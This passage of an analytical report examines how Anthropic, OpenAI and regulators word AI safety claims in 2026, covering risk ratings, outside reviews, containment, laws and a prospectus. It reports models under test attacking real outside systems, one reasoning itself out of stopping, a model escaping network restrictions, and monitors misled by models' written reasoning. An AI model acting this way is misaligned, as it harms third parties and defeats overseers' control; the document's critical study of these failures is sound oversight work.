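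The rating for automated research is ambiguous in the same way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the risk report, reports that this rating "stays at" low, but the February table lists it as "very low", so either the rating rose or the two terms overlap.

The decision to raise the misalignment rating was also "genuinely contested" inside the company, with senior staff on both sides, according to a review that Anthropic printed in the report. Kent found a similar dispute at the CIA, but he could ask his colleagues for their odds. Two executives who both thought the chance was 1% might have disagreed only about whether to call it "low" or "very low". But if one thought it was 0.1% and the other 5%, they disagreed about the danger itself, which readers would have wanted to know.

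### Who checked the ratings

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work on misalignment since the pilot, with varying access. For the pilot, it saw unredacted drafts and other material. Bowman and colleagues report that both METR and an internal review team endorsed the overall rating but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning behind it. The authors largely agreed with the reviews and chose to publish before settling the remaining disagreements. They say the process led them to substantially revise their account of the dangers and to change how they trained later models so that the models' written reasoning would be easier to monitor.

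In early 2026 METR reviewed two versions of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. After METR reviewed the version dated 11 February, Anthropic sent it a revised one on 3 March, and METR expected the company to publish something similar. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the revised version "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in some places.

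METR had much less information when it reviewed the August argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers state that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but did not alter any of their conclusions.

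A company's veto over publication makes a favourable review weaker evidence, even if the company never uses the veto, because readers cannot know whether it blocked other reviews. METR expected different terms for future work. For its November review of the section on automated research, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

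Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to govern the company, can also request an outside review of a risk report. It did not request one in August, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Before April 2026, even a reviewer with every document Anthropic had written about its safeguards could have missed the filter gap, because Anthropic did not yet know about it. Finding it would have required someone to check the traffic.

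Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5, one of its own models, review the August section on misalignment. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The model took 24 minutes. Its review opens with the conflict of interest ("I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models") and describes the section as candid and largely faithful to the record.

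That favourable verdict is weak evidence on the main question, because a misaligned Mythos 5 that was good at hiding it could have written the same thing. Its criticisms are more useful, because people at Anthropic can check them against the company's records. It described one passage as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had repeatedly failed, and that some tests had leaked into that data. A model trained on a test may pass it without having the property the test is meant to measure.

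The review also objected that Anthropic had removed all mention of an incident that Mythos 5 judged among the most informative about the models' alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have published a less detailed account instead. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail. It published the report with the incident still redacted.

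## "No internet access": claims about isolated test environments in 2026

Anthropic's filter gap lasted eleven months because the company assumed a safeguard was running where it was not. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also learned that some of their test environments were less isolated than they had assumed. Developers test whether new models can hack into computers, usually with the normal safeguards off, so they try to isolate the test environment from the outside world.

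"The model has no internet access" is an absolute claim about the model's surroundings. It is a safe claim about a machine with no radio and no cable, but these test environments depended on software settings and network controls, which can be wrong or fail.

In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that models under test had reached other organisations' systems. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but this was false from the start because a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner Irregular knew. OpenAI's models got past working controls. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls these "controls intended to isolate them", which states their purpose without claiming that they succeed. Anthropic could have found its mistake by checking the connection before each test, but that would not have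 helped OpenAI, which needed to know whether a capable model could defeat the controls.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. But the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, so the incident did not disprove any claim of isolation.

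### Three incidents, then four

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents within a day. It made them public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found a set that its search had missed. These runs also had internet access, and one contained a fourth incident. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, along with the results of a much larger search.

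| Date | What Anthropic reported | What the search covered | What the search could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Three incidents | 141,006 hacking tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet | Incidents in tests that Anthropic had wrongly left out |
| 9 September | A fourth incident, from January | The transcripts missed in July | Incidents in training or in other kinds of test |
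| 9 September | No others "of similar or worse severity" | About 481 million transcripts, including training and many other tests | Milder incidents, and any that the search overlooked |

The July statement was still literally true in September, because Anthropic had said only that it "identified" three incidents. It had also written that the post reflected its "current understanding". But it said it had reviewed 141,006 runs, and it did not explain until September that an AI agent had done the searching. Automating the search was reasonable, since a person spending ten minutes on each run would have needed about 23,500 hours. The weak point was the choice of runs, because Anthropic searched those it believed could have reached the internet, and a false belief about internet access had led to the incidents.

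The July post also said that "the earliest incidents date to April". That was true of the three incidents known at the time, but many readers would have thought the problem began in April. The fourth incident moved the earliest known date back to January.

In July, Anthropic could have written a statement that would not have needed correcting in September: "An AI agent searched 141,006 hacking tests in which we believe Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, the earliest in April. There may be others, because we have not confirmed that the search covered every test with internet access, and we do not know how often it misses an incident."

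### What 481 million transcripts can show

The larger search began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then examined the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the impression that the search discovered the four incidents, but Anthropic already knew about all of them, so they serve as a test of the search. A search that missed half of such incidents would find all four only 6% of the time. Finding four out of four supports a 95% upper bound of about 53% on the share of incidents that the search misses. This bound may be too low, because Anthropic widened the search after finding these incidents, and all four came from tests built by the same partner. An incident of a different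 kind might be harder to spot. The company could get a much better estimate by planting a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

The number of transcripts is also a poor measure of how risky the tests were. In July, Anthropic reported incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In September, it reported seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had added training runs and many tests that did not involve hacking, where such incidents were much less likely, not because Claude had become 3,000 times safer. To estimate the risk, a reader would need to know how many hacking tests actually had an open connection.

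The phrase "similar or worse severity" does not rule out milder incidents. The statement also covers only Anthropic's own transcripts, so it excludes the incident at the UK institute.

### What Claude "believed"

In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In September Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims" when its only evidence was Claude's written reasoning.

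Anthropic had meanwhile run experiments on the Mythos 5 incident, in which researchers restarted the model from a point in the recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and now describes the behaviour as misaligned.

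The newest of the three models in the July report had stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic listed this among its reasons for "cautious optimism", though it also warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. In the experiments, however, the same model usually continued the attack when researchers restarted it from points in that run, so the original run may have ended well only by luck.

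### A request to rule things out

Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, sent Anthropic a list of questions in August and considered its reply insufficient. In a follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) asked whether the company could "now affirm that these three incidents are the only ones" and whether it would commit to safeguards "that guarantee no recurrence".

The correct answer to Casar's question about the three incidents was no, because Anthropic had found the fourth in August, though it didn't tell the public until a week after his letter. Casar had also relied on the April date when he wrote that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, but the January incident went undetected for about seven.

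Anthropic could not honestly have said there were only three incidents, even if there had been no fourth. It could have said what it searched and how often the search would miss an incident. Guaranteeing that it wouldn't happen again would have been worse, because a company that gives such a guarantee has a reason to play down the next warning sign, as Japan's nuclear operators did.

Casar also wanted evidence other than transcripts. He was troubled that Mythos 5 had correctly reasoned that its actions would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, and then argued itself out of stopping. He said this was the kind of possibility he had asked Anthropic to rule out.

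No single kind of record can do that. A transcript contains the model's written reasoning, its commands and their results. A network log lists the connections an environment made, regardless of what the model wrote about them, so it could reveal an incident that a transcript search missed. But a log exists only if somebody recorded the traffic, and it does not show whether the model recognised its target as real. Anthropic needed the restart experiments to investigate that, and even they gave only indirect evidence.

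A model's written reasoning can also mislead an automated reader. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts afterwards, on the incidents. In the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the written reasoning described the systems as simulated. It flagged about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. But in the run where the model eventually stopped, the monitor flagged nothing without the reasoning, because the model had noted the harm there. Having monitors ignore the reasoning therefore doesn't fix the problem.

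Casar's factual questions were easier to answer. He asked how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment, and whether anyone had noticed unusual traffic before the July review. Anthropic could answer the first with a number and the second with a yes or no, and an investigator could check both answers.

He also objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its claim that the safeguards on released models would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic's September tests gave the claim some support. Its filters against hacking would have blocked all three original incidents, and a separate safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two. Outsiders still could not repeat most of these tests, because Anthropic released only the Mythos 5 transcript. METR is better placed to check, because its agreement with Anthropic, which initially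 runs for eight weeks, gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

### OpenAI's statements before and after its pause

After the July disclosure, OpenAI rearranged its network so that a breach of one computing job could not by itself open a path to the internet, SecurityWeek reported in August. OpenAI also gave staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert from its monitoring system was false. If they could not, OpenAI wrote, they were "expected to pause" the activity.

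On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI's safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and had relied on monitoring to catch any breach, according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But stopping the model took 2.5 hours, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed.

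OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In the following weeks it made several claims about containment, including in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. Some are design statements, which describe how the system is supposed to work. Others report measured performance or promise future conduct.

| Statement | Type | What an outsider would need to check it |
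|---|---|---|
| Frontier models train with no live internet access | Design statement, and a promise about future runs | Permission to try to connect from inside the environment, and network logs from every run |
| OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment | Promise of a continuing practice | The number and variety of attacks, every success, and the fix that followed |
| Model output stops within 35 seconds of a halt order | Worded as measured performance | The results of surprise drills, including the slowest |
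| Output also stops if the control system itself fails | Design statement | A drill in which someone switches the control system off |
| OpenAI will reduce the 35 seconds to zero | Promise | A deadline, and later drill results |

#### No live internet access

In October 2026, Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that the company would no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure as its reasons.

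The model in the September incident was already supposed to have no live internet access and to search only a stored copy of the web. An outsider therefore needs evidence that the isolation works better now than it did then. OpenAI says it has since added blocks in two independent layers. If the layers are independent, a single mistake should no longer be enough to let a model reach the internet, but an outsider would have to look for faults that could disable both.

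The claim also covers only training, which takes place inside isolated environments. Once a model passes an internal review, OpenAI's staff can use it for everyday work before its public release. At that stage, 日本時事新聞 reports, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk and relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. Someone who has read only that OpenAI trains its models offline might not expect a model to be online before its release.

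#### Continual testing of the containment

OpenAI "continually" has several of its strongest models work together to try to break out. This is better evidence than a network diagram, but readers cannot tell from "continually" how many attacks there have been or how many succeeded. By the rule of three, 300 failed attacks would support an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, but only if they were independent and all came after the latest repair.

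The results would also apply only to attackers about as capable as the ones in the test. A company training a stronger model has to argue that the barriers will hold against that model too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls rigorous safety cases for training an "aspirational north star".

#### Thirty-five seconds

The 35-second figure is the most precise of these claims. It applies to Control Room, a central system that can stop research jobs by refusing a model's next request for computing. OpenAI's *Control Room* counts the time from "a decision to intervene", while a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), counts it from the moment Control Room receives the order. The two times would differ if someone decided to stop a job but took ten minutes to send the order.

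Neither version includes the time before the decision, which is where a long delay is most likely. If staff took two hours to decide, a model would run for two hours and 35 seconds. OpenAI says its monitoring now stops a job automatically when it detects contact with the internet, which should remove most of that delay. But an automatic shutdown reportedly failed in September, so an outsider would want to see the total time from first contact to the end of output, measured in unannounced drills.

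It is also unclear whether anyone measured the 35 seconds in drills. 凤凰网 reports that the delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions that the system checks before letting a model continue, so the figure may be a maximum that engineers calculated from the design. Drills could easily test it. If 300 surprise drills all ended within 35 seconds, OpenAI could say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of stops under similar conditions would take longer.

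How much a model can do in 35 seconds depends on how many copies are running. OpenAI gives the example of a mathematics project with 10,000 agents. Together, that many agents would do about 97 hours of work in 35 seconds. The claim also concerns the model's output, so a program the model had already started on an outside computer could keep running.

The safeguard that stops output if Control Room itself fails now covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to its other research jobs. OpenAI's goal of an immediate stop would be easier to check if it were stated as a number with a date, such as "under one second by June 2027".

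## What laws and regulators require companies to say

Governments now require AI companies to make certain statements about risk, and can punish some false ones. No law required OpenAI to publish its 35-second figure, but California could fine the company if the figure misled people about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk. The table lists the main rules in the European Union and the United States.

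| Rule | What a company must state or do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Judge the residual risk acceptable; declare accuracy and how it was measured | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, for example by following a code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
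| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| US consumer protection law | Have evidence for factual claims to consumers | In force; FTC inquiry under way |
| White House Accord | Hire outside auditors; set minimum standards of internal control | Voluntary; due 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
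| US securities law | Tell investors about material risks | In force; Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026 |

### The European Union: "acceptable" without a number

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems cover, for example, software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Article 9 requires the developer to reduce the dangers until the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and overall. The Act does not define an acceptable level. The Kalkar ruling left a similar gap in German nuclear law, but there a public authority decided which risks to accept. Under the AI Act the developer usually decides, and most of these systems can go on sale without an outside body checking that decision.

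Article 15 requires the developer to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The accuracy must be "appropriate", but the article sets no minimum. The choice of metric matters because, if 5% of patients have a disease, software that calls every patient healthy is 95% accurate. Article 13 makes the declaration more useful by requiring the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy. Workado's customers would have learned more from a warning about non-academic text than from the 98% figure.

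These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them, partly because the technical standards that would define such terms were late. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, and can show they meet them by following a voluntary code of practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company that follows the code might publish. The company always examines four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. For each, it defines risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its models have not reached. It explains how it decides whether a risk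 is acceptable and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. Before releasing a model, it sends the EU's AI Office a model report with its assessment. It repeats the assessment for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The public may see only a summary.

The code does not specify where the tiers begin. In METR's example for cyberattacks, a model reaches the tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. An outsider with access to the model and a set of timed challenges could check that. The safety margin can also be expressed as a number. A company that adds safeguards once its model can handle four-hour challenges has left a twofold margin. That would be enough if better tools later doubled the length of the challenges the model could handle, but not if they tripled it.

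METR warns that the safeguards in its example may be inadequate and that it does not recommend the framework as a whole.

### California and New York

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. It lets developers choose their own capability thresholds and sets no maximum probability for a catastrophe.

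The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions matter, because a developer can sincerely believe something it never checked. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological weapons "very low" while its filters were off for about 50,000 contractors. Nobody has suggested that the company knew the filters were off. The exception's protection would probably depend on whether a careful company would have tested that the filters were running everywhere.

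Vague wording makes the ban harder to enforce. An attorney general could disprove "every user's requests pass through our filters" by finding one group whose requests did not, but would have to establish what "very low" meant before showing that it was false.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended law drops the ban on release and requires companies to publish their frameworks, as California does. It also lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows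 15 days.

### How OpenAI answers

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code. The company kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

The most definite commitments in OpenAI's framework are procedural. OpenAI will assess the framework at least once every 12 months, publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, and decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Outsiders can check the dates of published changes against these deadlines. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk is above "acceptable" levels unless extra safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk". The framework defines neither phrase, although this commitment sounds just as firm as the others.

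OpenAI describes other parts as judgement. Its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It also promises "appropriate safety margins" and gives one example: it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. This does provide a margin, but readers cannot measure it.

OpenAI's framework also treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. This is sensible, but a lower bound cannot show that an ability is absent, and OpenAI still relies on some tests to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI says it also considers expert testing and outside evaluations, but it does not say how much of this evidence would be enough.

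OpenAI's framework contains few measurements. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of the four dangers, but the framework includes none of these probabilities. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as an attempt to quantify abilities, yet a model reaches the second tier by giving "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". METR's eight-hour challenge is far easier to test than this criterion. For manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets out no tiers and expects to rely more on monitoring after release.

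OpenAI publishes test results in its system cards and model reports, so a policy document does not need to include them. A policy should, however, state the maximum acceptable probability of harm, because without it a reader cannot use the test results to judge whether OpenAI followed its own rule.

OpenAI's framework sets the severity threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. These figures match those in California's SB 53, except that OpenAI does not mention serious injuries. An attack that badly injured 200 people and killed no one would count under SB 53. OpenAI writes that its definition "includes" risks that meet these thresholds, so it may cover that attack too, but the wording does not make this clear.

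OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risk acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". This requirement could improve safety assurances considerably. For example, if Anthropic had written beside its February rating that the rating depended on filters running for every user it had not exempted, an engineer reading this would have known what to check.

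### The FTC and the White House

The FTC already requires companies to have evidence for their advertising claims, as its orders against IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado showed. In the summer of 2026 it opened an inquiry into AI companies, and in October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Investigators can use these documents to compare what a company told customers with what it knew at the time.

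On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies had also received such demands. The agency uses these demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, so they do not show that anyone broke the law.

Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, wrote in the IntelliVision case that a company needs evidence for every reasonable meaning of a word it leaves undefined. If the agency applied that reasoning to "safe", a company might need evidence that its chatbot was safe for children as well as adults, and in long conversations as well as short ones. But the FTC's power covers practices that deceive consumers or are unfair to them. That clearly includes advertisements, but it may not include a technical risk report written for researchers.

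The White House has taken a looser approach. It signed an Accord with AI companies in September 2026, which a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls "nonbinding". On 3 December its task force and the companies set dates for four of the Accord's goals. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies involved as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards of internal control are due by 31 January 2027. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

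The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write. Until AI auditors have similar rules, they can confirm that a company follows its own policy but have no agreed basis for judging whether the policy is good enough.

Some auditors have criticized this arrangement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors work for firms that stand to gain from such rules, and Desai's sells accredited AI assessments. Their argument is still plausible, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a cheap and undemanding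 one.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must warn investors about material risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 has about 69,800 words of these warnings, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic's warnings cover many of the same subjects as its safety documents.

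| Subject | Prospectus, October 2026 | Public safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by autonomous AI | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Risk from misalignment is "low" (August) |
| Measuring alignment | The company's ability to do this "may decline" | Models' awareness of being tested is "unlikely" to have significantly undermined the conclusions (June) |
| Automated research | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold | AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (August) |
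| Models that hacked real systems | No evidence that they pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks | The behaviour was misaligned (September) |

The prospectus does not contradict the safety documents, although it sounds more alarming in the first three rows. Anything with a probability above zero "could" happen, so a company can warn that its models could cause a catastrophe and also rate the risk "low". The documents also cover different periods, since "may decline" refers to future models and the June conclusion was about tests that Anthropic had already done.

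In the last row, the prospectus is the more reassuring document. Anthropic had found one of the models biased towards continuing its task, but a model can have that bias without a goal beyond the task. The sentence in the prospectus may therefore be accurate, but an investor could easily take it to mean that the models were not misaligned.

Some warnings go further than Anthropic's ratings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's statement that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company also warns that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, because models perform a growing share of it. The same models could create a danger and weaken the research meant to find it, which makes them a possible common cause of failure.

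Readers disagree about how candid the prospectus is. Mills, comparing it with other companies' prospectuses, calls it "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, compares it with what Anthropic usually says and concludes that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly. The prospectus's length is not evidence for either view, because a company has more to fear from leaving out a risk than from including an unnecessary one.

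The filing's purpose also limits its scope. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a warning that safety measures may not keep up with the models. The warning lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulation, damage to the company's reputation and harm to "our business". Before the filing, the news site The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in such terms, because securities law treats the worst outcome as financial.

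In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) calls on Anthropic to publish a second statement about harms to everyone else. He reports that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. His proposal draws on a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam, so he is not a neutral judge of what the prospectus omits.

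### Does liability make companies vaguer?

A company's lawyers have reason to prefer "low" to "below one in 1,000" because an opponent can prove a number wrong. In its prospectus, Anthropic treats its openness about AI as a legal risk because its public statements "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. It also warns that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

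OpenAI's two frameworks offer a way to test whether liability discourages precision, because OpenAI wrote both but only the newer one is its formal answer to regulators. The older framework gives a number for its Critical threshold for AI research, a fivefold speed-up. The newer one covers self-improving AI under loss of control but omits that number, while its thresholds for deaths and damage match those in the statute. So OpenAI repeated the law's numbers but left out one it had chosen itself. This is consistent with liability discouraging precision, though OpenAI may have omitted the number because the law categorizes the dangers differently.

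Anthropic also has a voluntary policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the framework is weaker than the policy and contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Under SB 53, a company can be penalised for breaking a promise in its legal framework, which gives it a reason to put its more ambitious promises elsewhere.

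The history of the voluntary policy is weaker evidence. Anthropic once described it as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic called it a "voluntary framework" and dropped its promise to pause alone. The timing is consistent with the law having played a part, but the company gave other reasons, including ambiguous tests and competitors who had not made the same promise. GovAI thinks admitting such constraints is better, on balance, than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. The old promise was also ambiguous. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers disagree about whether such commitments ever meant that a company would pause if its rivals did not.

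California's penalty is probably too small to explain much of this. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Lawsuits by shareholders could cost far more.

Shareholder lawsuits can also push companies towards statements they can prove. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders *could* misuse its users' data when this had already happened. A company that knows of an incident therefore takes a risk if it describes the danger as hypothetical. Anthropic's prospectus includes facts about incidents that an investigator could check. Anthropic said that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that one of them had used a discovered password to gain administrator access, changed settings and reached someone's personal information.

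Opinions carry some legal risk as well. In a 2015 case against Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share-offering document is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, "we believe the risk is low" could mislead investors if the company had hardly tested for the danger.

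Anthropic's statements about the hacking incidents also became narrower. It had told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz notes that it later withdrew this claim about the models' motives. In the prospectus it wrote only that it had found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned tasks. That statement is easier to defend, but its value depends on how well the company looked. Public criticism and new experiments may explain the change better than fear of a lawsuit does.

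The effect of liability depends on what the law punishes. If it punishes broken promises, a company can protect itself by promising less. If it requires evidence for every reasonable meaning of a claim, as Ferguson would, a vague word is harder to defend than a precise one. Consumer law can also apply to general reassurances. Curi reports that on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. A company can avoid either kind of liability by saying nothing, unless a law such as SB 53 requires it to publish.

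Anthropic's prospectus contains evidence for both arguments. It is specific about what the company's models have already done, where leaving out a known fact could bring a lawsuit. It mostly uses "could" and "may" to describe what they might do next, where nobody can yet prove the company wrong.

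## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares thirteen assurances about reactors, spacecraft, aircraft, a particle accelerator and AI products. The wording for Fukushima comes from TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), which describes what the company told the Japanese government in 1966 when it applied to build the plant. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, discusses the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an accelerator at Brookhaven. Some people feared it could produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself.

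| Case | Wording | Type | Evidence behind it | What happened | Who found the problem, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors, 1975 | One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years | Numeric | Failure rates of parts, combined in event and fault trees | Reviewers found the error bands too narrow; a core partly melted in 1979 | Outside reviewers, 3 years |
| Fukushima, 1966 | Safety equipment "would reliably operate" | Absolute | Duplicate equipment, designed for the highest tsunami on record | An earthquake and tsunami disabled nearly all of it | An accident, almost 45 years |
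| RHIC, 1999 | Risk below two in a billion per year | Numeric | Data on cosmic rays and about 30 steps of physics | No disaster, but the argument had a flaw | Outside researchers, after 5 years of operation |
| Space Shuttle, 1980s | One loss in 100,000 flights | Numeric | Engineering judgement | Two losses in 135 flights | An accident, on the 25th flight |
| Boeing 737 MAX | An MCAS fault is "major" (limit: one in 100,000 flight hours) | Verbal, with a numeric limit | Simulator tests without the faulty sensor | Two crashes killed 346 people | An accident, 6 years after a Boeing pilot responded too slowly in a simulator |
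| Lexis+ AI | "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" | Absolute | Software that searches a legal database | 17% of test answers contained a hallucination | Outside researchers, within a year |
| IntelliVision | "zero gender or racial bias" | Absolute | No tests of bias, according to the FTC | Government tests showed unequal error rates | A regulator, time unknown |
| Workado | 98% accurate | Numeric | No reliable tests, according to the FTC | About 53% accurate on non-academic text | A regulator, time unknown |
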